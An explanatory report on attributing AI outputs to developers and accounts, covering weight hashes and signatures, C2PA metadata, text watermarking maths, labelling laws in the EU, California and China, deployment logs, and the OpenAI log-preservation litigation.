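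Licences also differed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs of models, and the changes tended to be from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the agreement, but models under it often have descendants whose licences contain no such condition. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs the threat of legal enforcement. Contract terms alone therefore can't be relied on to keep the original developer's name attached to later versions of a model.

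### Tying an entry to the weights

A name in a register is easy to attach to the wrong file. A hash and a digital signature can bind the entry to one exact set of weights. SHA-256, a widely used method of hashing, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. A developer and an investigator could use it as follows:

1. The developer computes the hash of the weights. Large models come in several files, so it hashes each file and then hashes the list of results.
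2. It signs that final hash with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should hold. The register stores the hash, the signature and the matching public key next to the developer's legal name.
3. An investigator who obtains a copy of the weights, perhaps from a seized server, computes the hash herself. If it matches the entry, she has the registered model, bit for bit.
4. She uses the public key to check the signature. If it is valid, someone with the developer's private key approved exactly those weights.

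The hash identifies the file, and the signature connects it to a party. Neither proves who trained the model, because anyone can download an open-weight model and sign it. Someone who steals a developer's private key can also sign in the developer's name. The register's operator therefore has to check who owns each key before accepting an entry, and let owners cancel stolen keys.

Even the smallest change to the weights breaks the match. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, in a pattern nobody can predict. Hash functions are designed this way so that a forger can't adjust a file little by little until it has the hash he wants. But it also means the hash can't measure similarity. If the software firm trains the laboratory's model on one more question about medicines, the new hash differs from the old one as much as an unrelated model's would. Lowering the numerical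 precision or saving identical numbers in another file format has the same effect.

A developer that modifies a model could register the new hash, sign it and include the parent's hash in the entry, much as a lettuce processor that mixes lots links its new lot code to the old ones under the US food rule. If the original laboratory later found a fault in its model, it could follow those links and warn the firms that had built on it. This works only if every firm in the chain makes an entry, and the missing cards on Hugging Face suggest that many wouldn't do so voluntarily.

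A customer cannot use a hash or signature alone to identify a model running on someone else's server. The hash has to be computed from the weights, which stay with the host, and the customer receives only text. If she asks for the hash, the host can copy the right one from the register while running a different model. A signature on the answer would prove which company sent it, but the company could sign any model's output. To connect the registered hash to the running model, the host would need something like the sealed area of a chip described earlier, which can report what it has loaded. Without that, a pharmacy that pays for a registered model has to trust the host or test the answers.

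## Marks carried by the output: signed metadata and watermarks

A hash in a register helps only someone who can obtain the model's weights, and a person harmed by an AI system usually has only the output. Some companies therefore mark the output itself with information about its origin. Signed metadata is a record attached to a file and protected by a digital signature. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content that a detector can find, such as a slight preference for certain words or tiny changes to an image's pixels.

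Many such marks show only that an AI system made the content. That may be enough to warn viewers about a fake video of a politician, but it does little to help an investigator find out who is accountable for the video, because thousands of systems could have made it. The investigator needs a mark that identifies the AI company and, if possible, the model version and a number the company can look up.

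### What the rules require a mark to name

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs so that software can recognise them as artificial. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a provider can comply. The code is voluntary, but by 18 November 2026 its section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

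The code requires signatories to record in a file's metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content. It only encourages them to add the system's name, the company's name and the time, and says they "may" include the model's identifier and version number. Signatories must also watermark the content, unless it is very short text.

In practice this flag can also point to a particular company. Signatories have to sign the metadata, and a signature identifies the signer. They must also offer a detector that shows whether their own system produced the content, so a positive result points to one company. That may be the wrong company, however, because the code lets signatories rely on marks added by an upstream developer or a specialist firm. In the pharmacy case, a watermark built into the laboratory's open-weight model could lead the investigator to the laboratory, which does not know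 that the pharmacy exists.

The marking duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can share one detector, adopt a common method for routing each query to the right detector, or put a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

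Until then, an investigator with an unidentified picture has to try one company's detector after another, and the chance of a false match grows with each one. If she tried 100 detectors on a photograph made without any use of AI, and each had a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false match would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The code calls for low error rates but doesn't specify a figure.

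Two of the code's less prominent rules would help investigators. Anyone who uses a detector must be able to download a signed copy of the result that could later serve as evidence. The copy must include a hash of the content and the time of the check. A company that shuts down its own detector without replacing it must give the detector to the authorities, so they can still recognise old outputs after the company has closed.

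California requires much more detail. Its AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and lawmakers amended it on 30 September. According to the amended text published by CalMatters (2026), every image, video or audio file that a covered system creates or alters must carry a hidden disclosure, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version information, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can instead link to a permanent web page with this information, so a watermark would need to hold only a short code.

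The amendment removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now applies to small providers too (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). But the duty to mark outputs doesn't cover text, and the Act doesn't define "version information". A company that labeled every image "GPT-4o" might argue that it had complied, although that name referred to several sets of weights in 2025.

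China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require providers to put their name or code and a reference number for the content into the metadata of each generated file (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025, AGORA's English translation). A mandatory national standard, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, sets the metadata format. One field holds a 1 if the content is AI-generated, a 2 if it may be, and a 3 if someone suspects it is. Other fields record the producer and the platform that distributed the file, along with the reference number each gave the content.

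The distributor's fields give this standard an advantage over the other two regimes, because they record one step of the file's route as well as its source. But there is only one set, so a video that has passed through three platforms can't properly carry the names of all three. The standard also doesn't require a signature. Providers can put security information in a reserved field, but if they leave it empty, anyone who can edit the metadata can insert another company's name.

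| What the mark must contain | EU code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| That AI made or changed the content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the company | Encouraged | Yes | Name or code |
| Name of the system | Encouraged | Yes | No |
| Version | Optional | Yes | No |
| Time | Time-stamp on the signature | Yes | No |
| Unique number for the content | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Digital signature | Yes, on metadata | Only if the chosen standard needs one | Optional |
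| Watermark | Yes, except for very short text | Any method that is very hard to remove | Encouraged |
| Plain text | Watermark above 200 tokens | Not covered | Visible label, and metadata if it is in a file |

California's rule is the most useful of the three for tracing an image, and it gives no help with a chatbot's answer.

None of these regimes requires a mark to name the account used to generate the content. The EU code directs signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata it encourages, and California generally bars the public checking tool from displaying personal information. Leaving the user out makes sense because a mark that named the user would expose any journalist or patient who shared an image. As a result, a Californian identifier or a Chinese content number can be traced to an account only if the company has recorded which account received it.

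### Signed metadata, step by step

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. The EU code does not mention it by name in its rule on signed metadata, but IPTC, the standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the rule's criteria. The process has five steps:

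1. The software or camera that makes a file writes a set of statements about it, such as which tool made it, what the tool did and whether it used AI.
2. It computes a hash of the content and includes it among the statements, which ties them to that one file.
3. It lists the statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the whole record, called a manifest, in the file. A trusted time-stamp can show when the signing took place.
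5. Someone who receives the file runs a validator. This checks the signature, compares the signer with a list of trusted signers, and computes the hash again to see whether the content still matches.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust decisions on the identity linked to the signing key. For an AI-generated image, the key normally belongs to the company that runs the tool, so the signature does not identify the person who typed the request. A person or organisation that wants to be named can add a separate signed statement in the format set out in CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, but a fraudster won't do so.

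Signing keys expire, and owners revoke them after a theft. With a trusted time-stamp, a validator checking a file ten years later can still establish that the key was valid on the day of signing.

A valid signature proves that the record is intact, that it belongs to this file and that a known signer made it. C2PA states that its credentials do not show whether the information is true. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot also produces a PDF dosing sheet that recommends 25 millilitres and carries the software firm's valid signature. The firm could hardly deny that its system had issued the sheet, and it would know that nobody had altered the number afterwards. But the signature would still be valid if the overflow model had written the sheet and the record wrongly named the firm's own model.

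The EU code requires signatories to protect their private keys except where that is impossible, such as in software that runs on the user's own computer. The user can access a key stored there, so a signature made with it is weak evidence of who produced the file. Open-weight models often run on users' own computers.

Signing protects the record from changes but doesn't keep it attached to the file. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the original's metadata. A file with no record may have come from an ordinary camera, from an AI system that doesn't use the standard, or through a service that removed the record.

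### Whether platforms keep the record

The last possibility is common. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight large social platforms, and all eight stripped the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it.

Other tests have measured whether platforms show viewers a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

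| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Indicator notes that all five platforms had promised to label such content. They fall short partly because they don't all read the same metadata fields. IPTC found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta's tool records the AI origin in a different part of the metadata. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's, although both companies use the same standard.

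These percentages probably overstate how useful the marks are for tracing. A platform can read the metadata, show the viewer a label saying "AI", and delete the record that named the company. The label would count as a success in Indicator's audit, but an investigator who downloaded the image would have no record to check. The Washington Post's result is more relevant to tracing, though it comes from a single clip.

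From 1 January 2027, California will forbid platforms with more than two million monthly users from knowingly stripping origin data or signatures that follow a widely adopted standard, where keeping them is technically feasible. A 2025 amendment to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) added this rule and also requires those platforms to show the name of the AI system and let users inspect the data. If they comply, the Washington Post's test should give very different results in 2027. The rule won't restore records that someone removed before uploading the file.

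### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no metadata, so any mark has to be in the choice of words. In the best-known scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software around the model combines a secret key with the preceding token before drawing each new one. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division changes at every position, so readers see nothing odd, but over a page the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

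A detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It reconstructs the division at each position, counts the green tokens, and computes:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each position. Text written without the key would contain about γT green tokens by chance. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical distance between the actual count in such text and γT. So z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

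Take a text of 200 tokens, which is about 150 English words, with half the vocabulary green and 130 green tokens:

z = (130 − 0.5 × 200) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

An unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times, so the score is strong evidence when checking a single suspicious letter. But a platform that scanned ten million unmarked posts of the same length would still get about 110 false matches, for the same reason that most alerts on medicine packs are false.

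The formula treats tokens as independent. Repeated phrases violate this assumption, because a phrase that happens to be green counts every time it appears. A well-designed detector therefore counts each repeated phrase only once.

Watermarking also requires the model to have a choice of words. In a poem, many continuations are about equally good, so the software can freely favour the green ones. When the model is copying out a law or a telephone number, only one token is right at each position, and a watermark strong enough to change that token would make the answer wrong.

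Anyone who runs an open-weight model with their own software can skip this step. The EU code encourages developers to build watermarks into the model, but developers of free and open-source models need only advise users in the documentation not to tamper with metadata marks.

### From one company to one account

With a single key, the company can establish only that the text probably came from its system. To find the account, it might give every customer a different key and test a suspicious text against all of them. With a million accounts and the same score of 4.2, the expected number of false matches is:

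1,000,000 × 1/90,000 ≈ 11

The company would end up with about twelve accounts, eleven of them innocent. It couldn't just pick the highest-scoring account, because some innocent accounts would probably score higher than the guilty one.

False matches are much less likely if the investigator already has a short list of suspects. With ten accounts on her list, the chance that any innocent one matches is about 1 in 9,000. Account-specific keys therefore work well for confirming a suspicion based on other evidence, but poorly for searching a large customer base.

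A stricter threshold makes false matches less likely but needs more text or a stronger watermark. To keep the chance of any false match among a million keys below 1%, the threshold has to be about 5.6. A 200-token text reaches that score with 140 green tokens. If the green share stays at 65%, as in the example, the text has to be about 350 tokens long. For a billion keys, the threshold rises to about 6.7 and the length to about 500 tokens.

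Another approach is to write the account number into the text. Distinguishing a billion accounts takes about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The software could use one group of tokens for each bit, favouring green tokens for a 1 and red tokens for a 0, and the detector would check which colour is more common in each group.

A 200-token text would have about seven tokens for each of the 30 bits. If the favoured colour turns up 65% of the time, the majority colour among seven tokens gives the right bit about 80% of the time, so the detector would read all 30 bits correctly in only about one in 800 texts (0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012). To read the whole number correctly 95% of the time, the scheme would need about 87 tokens per bit, or 2,600 in all (about 2,000 words), which is far longer than most messages.

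Better codes spread each bit over the whole text and correct errors, but information theory limits how short the text can be. At a green share of 65%, each token carries at most about 0.066 bits, so 30 bits need at least about 450 tokens. Using fewer tokens requires favouring the chosen tokens more strongly, which further restricts the model's choice of words.

Qu, Zheng and colleagues came closer to practical lengths in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (2025). They put 20 bits, enough for about a million accounts, into 200-token texts and recovered the complete number 97.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for an earlier method. Errors matter more here than in ordinary detection because, if nearly all the possible numbers belong to customers, misreading one bit will link the text to a real person who had nothing to do with it. At a 2.4% error rate, one text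 in 42 could lead to a wrong account unless the system reserved some bits for checking.

### Edited and forged marks

When people edit AI-written text, each edit weakens the pattern. In the Maryland scheme, the colour of a token depends on the token before it, so changing one word can also affect the next position. If an editor changed a fifth of the words in the example, at scattered places, about 64% of the positions would keep their original colour (0.8 × 0.8). The surplus of 30 green tokens would shrink to about 19 and the score to 2.7. Unmarked texts reach that score once in 300 times, which is too often to justify accusing anyone.

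Watermarks survive rewriting better in longer texts. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked texts. The detector then needed an average of 800 tokens to find the watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Identifying an account is harder than detecting a watermark, so Qu and colleagues' guarantee is smaller. Their 20-bit number survives an average of 17 inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in a 200-token text.

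Image watermarks have more room because an image has millions of pixels, but they too can fail when someone tries to remove them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several schemes and reduced the detection rate for the most resistant one to 43%. In June 2026, the author of California's amendment told legislators that some marking methods could not yet withstand deliberate attacks, or even some file compression and format changes (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000*, 2026).

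A forged mark sends an investigator to the wrong company instead of just leaving her without a lead, as a lost mark does. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev forged text watermarks without the key in more than 80% of attempts on average, at a cost of under $50. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025) offers a partial defence. It reports that the forgeries it examined left statistical traces, which a second test could find in long enough samples. A company can therefore sometimes show that it didn't write a text that carries its watermark, though forgers may learn to avoid those traces.

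Someone can misuse a watermark without forging it. Suppose the chatbot writes a marked text of 200 tokens with the correct dose of 2.5 millilitres, and someone deletes the decimal point before passing it on, changing the dose to 25. The score barely moves from 4.2, so the detector still attributes the text to the software firm. That is correct for almost every word, but not for the altered dose, which does the harm. Any watermark that survives small edits will survive this one. With signed metadata, by contrast, deleting the point changes the file's hash, and the validator reports a mismatch.

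The EU code requires most files to carry both a signature and a watermark. The best argument for this is that a signature is hard to fake but easy to lose, while a watermark stays with the content but gives weaker proof. An investigator can rely on a valid signature for the exact content, and if the signature is gone, she may still learn from the watermark which company to ask. Plain text has only the watermark, and the code acknowledges that watermarks in text may be less reliable. It therefore lets signatories restrict their text detectors to verified experts such as authorities, journalists and researchers, so the pharmacy's customer might have to ask one of these experts to run the test.

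### The chatbot's short answer

The test would be useless for the answer that put her in hospital. "Take 25 ml every six hours" is about ten tokens long. Even if all ten were green, an unmarked sentence of that length would also be all green once in 1,024 times (0.5¹⁰), and a perfect score is unlikely because there are so few ways to state a dose. Ten tokens that are each either green or red could distinguish at most 1,024 accounts, far fewer than a billion.

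None of the three sets of rules would fill this gap. The EU code requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens, and California's law doesn't cover text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms. China's rules would probably require the chatbot's window to display a notice such as "AI generated", which the screenshot might show. But the provider's code and the content number belong in a file's metadata, so an answer on a screen wouldn't carry them.

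A longer answer, with warnings and advice on storage, might be worth testing for a watermark. If the software firm and the overflow company used different keys, the investigator would have only two to try, and a score of 4.2 for one of them would be much better evidence of which model wrote the text than repeatedly questioning both models. The score still wouldn't show that the model had written "25" rather than "2.5".

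For short answers, a visible mark would work better than a hidden one. The software firm could sign each answer together with the time, the version and the route, and show the signature as a small square barcode next to the text. A common type of digital signature takes up only 64 bytes, so it would fit easily. The barcode would appear in the customer's screenshot, and an investigator could type in the answer and check that the signature matches those exact words. If someone moved the barcode to a different answer, the check would fail. A plain reference number would be simpler and would also survive a screenshot, but anyone could copy it next to other words, and it would help only if the software firm had kept the original answer.

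## Deployment logs: what must be recorded and who can check it

A reference number would identify an entry in a deployment log that contains the original answer. The system writes this log while it runs, recording the time, model version, account, input and output of each request.

Documentation written before release, such as a model card or the provider's technical file, can't replace a deployment log. A model card might correctly state that a pharmacy's chatbot gave the right dose in 99.9% of tests, but an investigator would still not know what dose the chatbot gave one customer on Saturday.

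### One entry for Saturday's answer

For the answer of 25 millilitres, the software firm's log would need an entry like this one. The values are again fictional.

| Field | Value | Link it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48213 | Output to system |
| Time | Saturday, 14:07:32 | Output to system, system to version |
| Question | "How much should I take?" | Output to system |
| Answer | "Take 25 ml every six hours" | Output to system |
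| Route | Overflow, server 12 | Output to system |
| Overflow company's request number | 90416 | Output to system, session to account |
| Weights | Hash reported by the overflow company | System to version |
| Precision and serving software | 8 bits, release 5.2 | System to version |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed 1188 | System to version |
| Reasoning effort | Low | System to version |
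| Standing instructions and filters | Twelfth and fourth editions | System to version |
| Reference documents | March leaflet, not passed to the model | System to version |
| Tools | Dose calculator unavailable | System to version |
| Client account and session | Pharmacy 0372, session 5521 | Session to account |
| Customer file | Pharmacy's company number and contract | Account to legal person |
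| Digest of the previous entry | 64 letters and digits | Protects all four from later changes |

The overflow company's request number lets an investigator match a request in that company's own log to this pharmacy, but it is easy to leave out because the chatbot works without it. The software firm can record only what the overflow company reported about the weights. The customer file entry points to records outside the log, and its reliability depends on how well the firm checked who opened the account.

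An entry like this may still not show what went wrong when people share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and model versions don't capture. If a pharmacist was supposed to approve each dose before the customer saw it, an investigator would also want to know whether she opened the answer, how long she looked at it and whether she could have changed it.

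### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or have changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The same records could also support an injured person's claim, though that isn't a listed purpose.

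The Act lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance note from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly presents much the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A firm that made this mistake with a recruitment tool could record all four items but not the model version.

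Engineers can also read the article more broadly. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* connects the first purpose to training records and data versions as well as the request log, so that someone can trace a bad output to the data behind it. Both readings are possible because the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and does not specify the details.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. National authorities can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons. The duties for stand-alone systems start in December 2027.

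The pharmacy's chatbot probably isn't high-risk, in which case the Act doesn't require anyone to log its answers. If it were high-risk, the software firm would have to keep its own logs, but the pharmacy might have none to keep, because both articles cover only logs under a company's own control. The overflow company supplies only a part of the system, so it might fall outside both articles even though it knows the most about the model that wrote the answer.

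### Harm that surfaces after nine months

Suppose the chatbot told another customer to take slightly too much of a medicine every day, and nine months later a doctor traced his liver damage to the dose. The minimum retention period could determine whether any record of the advice survived. The table shows what would happen to nine-month-old records under four sets of rules if each firm kept them only as long as required.

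| Record | Minimum period | Must it still exist after nine months? |
|---|---|---|
| Log of a high-risk AI system in the EU | 6 months | No |
| US food record under the older rule | 6 months to 2 years, depending on how fast the food spoils | Only if the food keeps for 60 days or more |
| US food record under the new traceability rule | 2 years | Yes, once the rule is in force |
| US transaction record for a medicine | 6 years | Yes |

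Keeping records for six months makes sense for lettuce, which people eat or throw away within weeks, but medicines can sit in a cupboard for years, and so can a printout of a chatbot's advice on how to take them. The AI Act allows for late questions in its documentation rules, which require a provider to keep its technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market. After nine months, an investigator could therefore read how the firm had tested the chatbot but might have no record of the advice that harmed the customer.

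Six months is a minimum, and a regulator could argue that a log of medical advice needs to be kept longer to suit its purpose. The serious objection to keeping entries longer is privacy, as storage would rarely be a good reason to refuse. If an entry takes up two kilobytes and a chatbot answers a million questions a day, six years of entries come to about 4.4 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

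### Recording changes and decisions

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, the computer scientists Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose a record that covers more than individual requests. It starts with the choice of a model and the data used to train it, and it continues through testing, deployment and any incidents. The design has three layers:

1. Small programs attached to the training and serving software report each event, such as the start of a training run or a change to the standing instructions. People record their own decisions with a separate tool, stating who approved a release, or who waived a check and why.
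2. A store adds each event to the end of the trail, with the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A hash links each event to the one before.
3. An auditor checks those links, then filters the events to see what was running at a given moment and who had approved it.

In the pharmacy case, such a trail could show who decided to send medical questions to the overflow model and whether anyone had tested it on them first. Kroll's definition of traceability requires this connection to human decisions. The software firm also wouldn't have to write out every version field for every answer. It could record a release number with each request, and the trail would show what that release contained.

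Companies that don't want to share their raw logs could still support an investigation across the supply chain. For example, a company that handles overflow requests could publish a signed pointer to its log entry, along with the model version and a hash of the weights, and keep the conversation private.

Ojewale and colleagues built part of this design as a small Python library that lets engineers attach the trail to common tools with little extra code. Nobody has yet shown that it helps in a real investigation, and they acknowledge that a sequence of events doesn't establish what caused what. In their sample log, one entry registers a dataset of film reviews and gives its version as "latest", which will refer to a different version after the next update. The hash protects that value from alteration, but an investigator still couldn't tell from it which version was used.

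### A chain of three entries

The library uses SHA-256, the hash function described earlier for model weights, to hash each entry together with the previous entry's digest (the hash output), so each digest depends on all earlier entries.

A toy version is easier to check by hand. We write each dose in tenths of a millilitre. To get an entry's digest, we multiply the previous digest by 31, add the dose and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed number, here 7.

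| Entry | Dose in the answer | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ml | 31 × 7 + 50 = 267 | 267 |
| 2 | 25 ml | 31 × 267 + 250 = 8,527 | 527 |
| 3 | 10 ml | 31 × 527 + 100 = 16,437 | 437 |

Suppose someone at the software firm changes the recorded second dose to 2.5 ml after the overdose. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 267 + 25 = 8,302, which gives a digest of 302. The digest in the log is still 527, so the auditor can tell the record was changed.

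But the firm controls the whole file, so it can also replace 527 with 302 and recalculate the third digest:

31 × 302 + 100 = 9,462, which gives 462

The altered chain is now consistent, so an auditor who has only the firm's file will accept it. She can detect the change only if someone outside the firm, such as a regulator, a time-stamping service or the pharmacy, already holds the original final digest, 437. A real digest is short and doesn't reveal the conversations, so the firm could easily send one out every hour. It could still rewrite entries made since it last sent a digest.

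The toy function has a weakness that SHA-256 is designed to avoid. If the firm also changed the third dose to 7.5 ml, the final digest would be 437 again (31 × 302 + 75 = 9,437) and would match the outside copy. With SHA-256, finding such a compensating change is practically impossible.

Ojewale and colleagues present outside time-stamping as a way to strengthen the log store, but it is essential when the company itself is under suspicion. Without a digest held elsewhere, the company could even delete the most recent entries, because a chain that stops early is still valid. Digital signatures don't solve this if the company holds the only signing key, since it can sign the altered log too.

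A chain can't reveal an event that the system never recorded. If the software failed to log the second answer, the third entry would follow directly from the first with a digest of 377 (31 × 267 + 100 = 8,377), and the firm would send 377 to the outside holder in good faith. Finding the gap takes other evidence. If the overflow company's log shows 1,000 requests from the software firm on Saturday and the firm's log shows 999, one is missing. The customer's screenshot could also reveal the gap, particularly if it shows an entry number that the log doesn't contain.

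### Finding the entry for a text

An investigator can go straight to the record if she has its entry number, but otherwise she has to search for the answer's text. For exact searches, the company can hash every stored answer and keep the hashes in a sorted index. It can then hash the text from the screenshot and look it up in a fraction of a second, even among billions of answers.

Short answers may produce many matches. The same sentence about 25 millilitres could be correct advice for another medicine, and the chatbot might have given it 40 times that year. The investigator would then need the time, the session or the customer's question to find the right one among the 40 entries.

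An exact search also fails if the customer retyped the answer and changed a single character. A similarity search works better because it compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Take 25 ml every six hours" contains four runs of three words. If she typed "6" instead of "six", two of the four would still match. The two sentences together contain six different runs, so one common measure of similarity gives 2/6, or about 33%.

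The original and "Take 2.5 ml every six hours" also have two matching runs and a score of 33%. The search can give a harmless spelling change and a tenfold dose change the same score, so someone has to read the candidates.

Keeping a log doesn't guarantee that anyone can search it. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee swore that the company had no way to search a large set of stored conversations for specific content, and that building one would be costly. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that this was false. They say OpenAI had already developed search tools, and had searched its API logs for the examples in The Times's complaint soon after the newspaper sued.

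OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The dispute took up months of court time. The News Plaintiffs also say OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. After that, an investigator may find that the company has the record but can't easily search it. The new US food rule requires a sortable spreadsheet, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for logs.

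The court eventually gave the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in it, or 1.2 per million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers dispute the sample, arguing that deletions and substitutions had skewed it. A sample can help show how often something happened, which is what the publishers want to know, but it is almost useless for finding one particular output. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a given conversation would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample.

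### Running the model again

If an answer wasn't logged, an investigator might try to recreate it by asking the same version the same question. She would also need the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws, and she probably wouldn't have it without a log entry.

Even recording the seed may not be enough to reproduce an output, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and every later token is then generated from different text.

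If a rerun doesn't reproduce the answer, that is weak evidence that the log is wrong or that the customer faked her screenshot. A successful rerun shows only that this version could have written the answer.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a log that lets an investigator find one harmful answer also lets a curious employee or a thief read other people's private conversations. OpenAI made this argument in the copyright case when the court ordered it to stop deleting conversations.

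On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, and removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. The order required it to keep this data for the covered services, including chats that users believed they had deleted.

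OpenAI's general duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also still had to save new output from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named.

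In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them were unrelated to the publishers' claims about outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang refused to reconsider, saying OpenAI hadn't shown how the disclosure would endanger users' privacy once the company had removed those details and a protective order limited use of the data.

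District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI ordinarily keeps tens of billions of such logs, so the sample was a small part of the total. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text. Conversations from after that change could have made copying look rarer than it had been under the earlier version. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that the main question in the case, whether training on the articles was fair use, was still before Stein in November.

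### Keeping records without exposing everyone

One reply to the privacy objection is to seal the records. OpenAI stored the preserved conversations separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team see them, and only to meet legal obligations. This reduces casual access, but the data can still leak. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it only as long as necessary.

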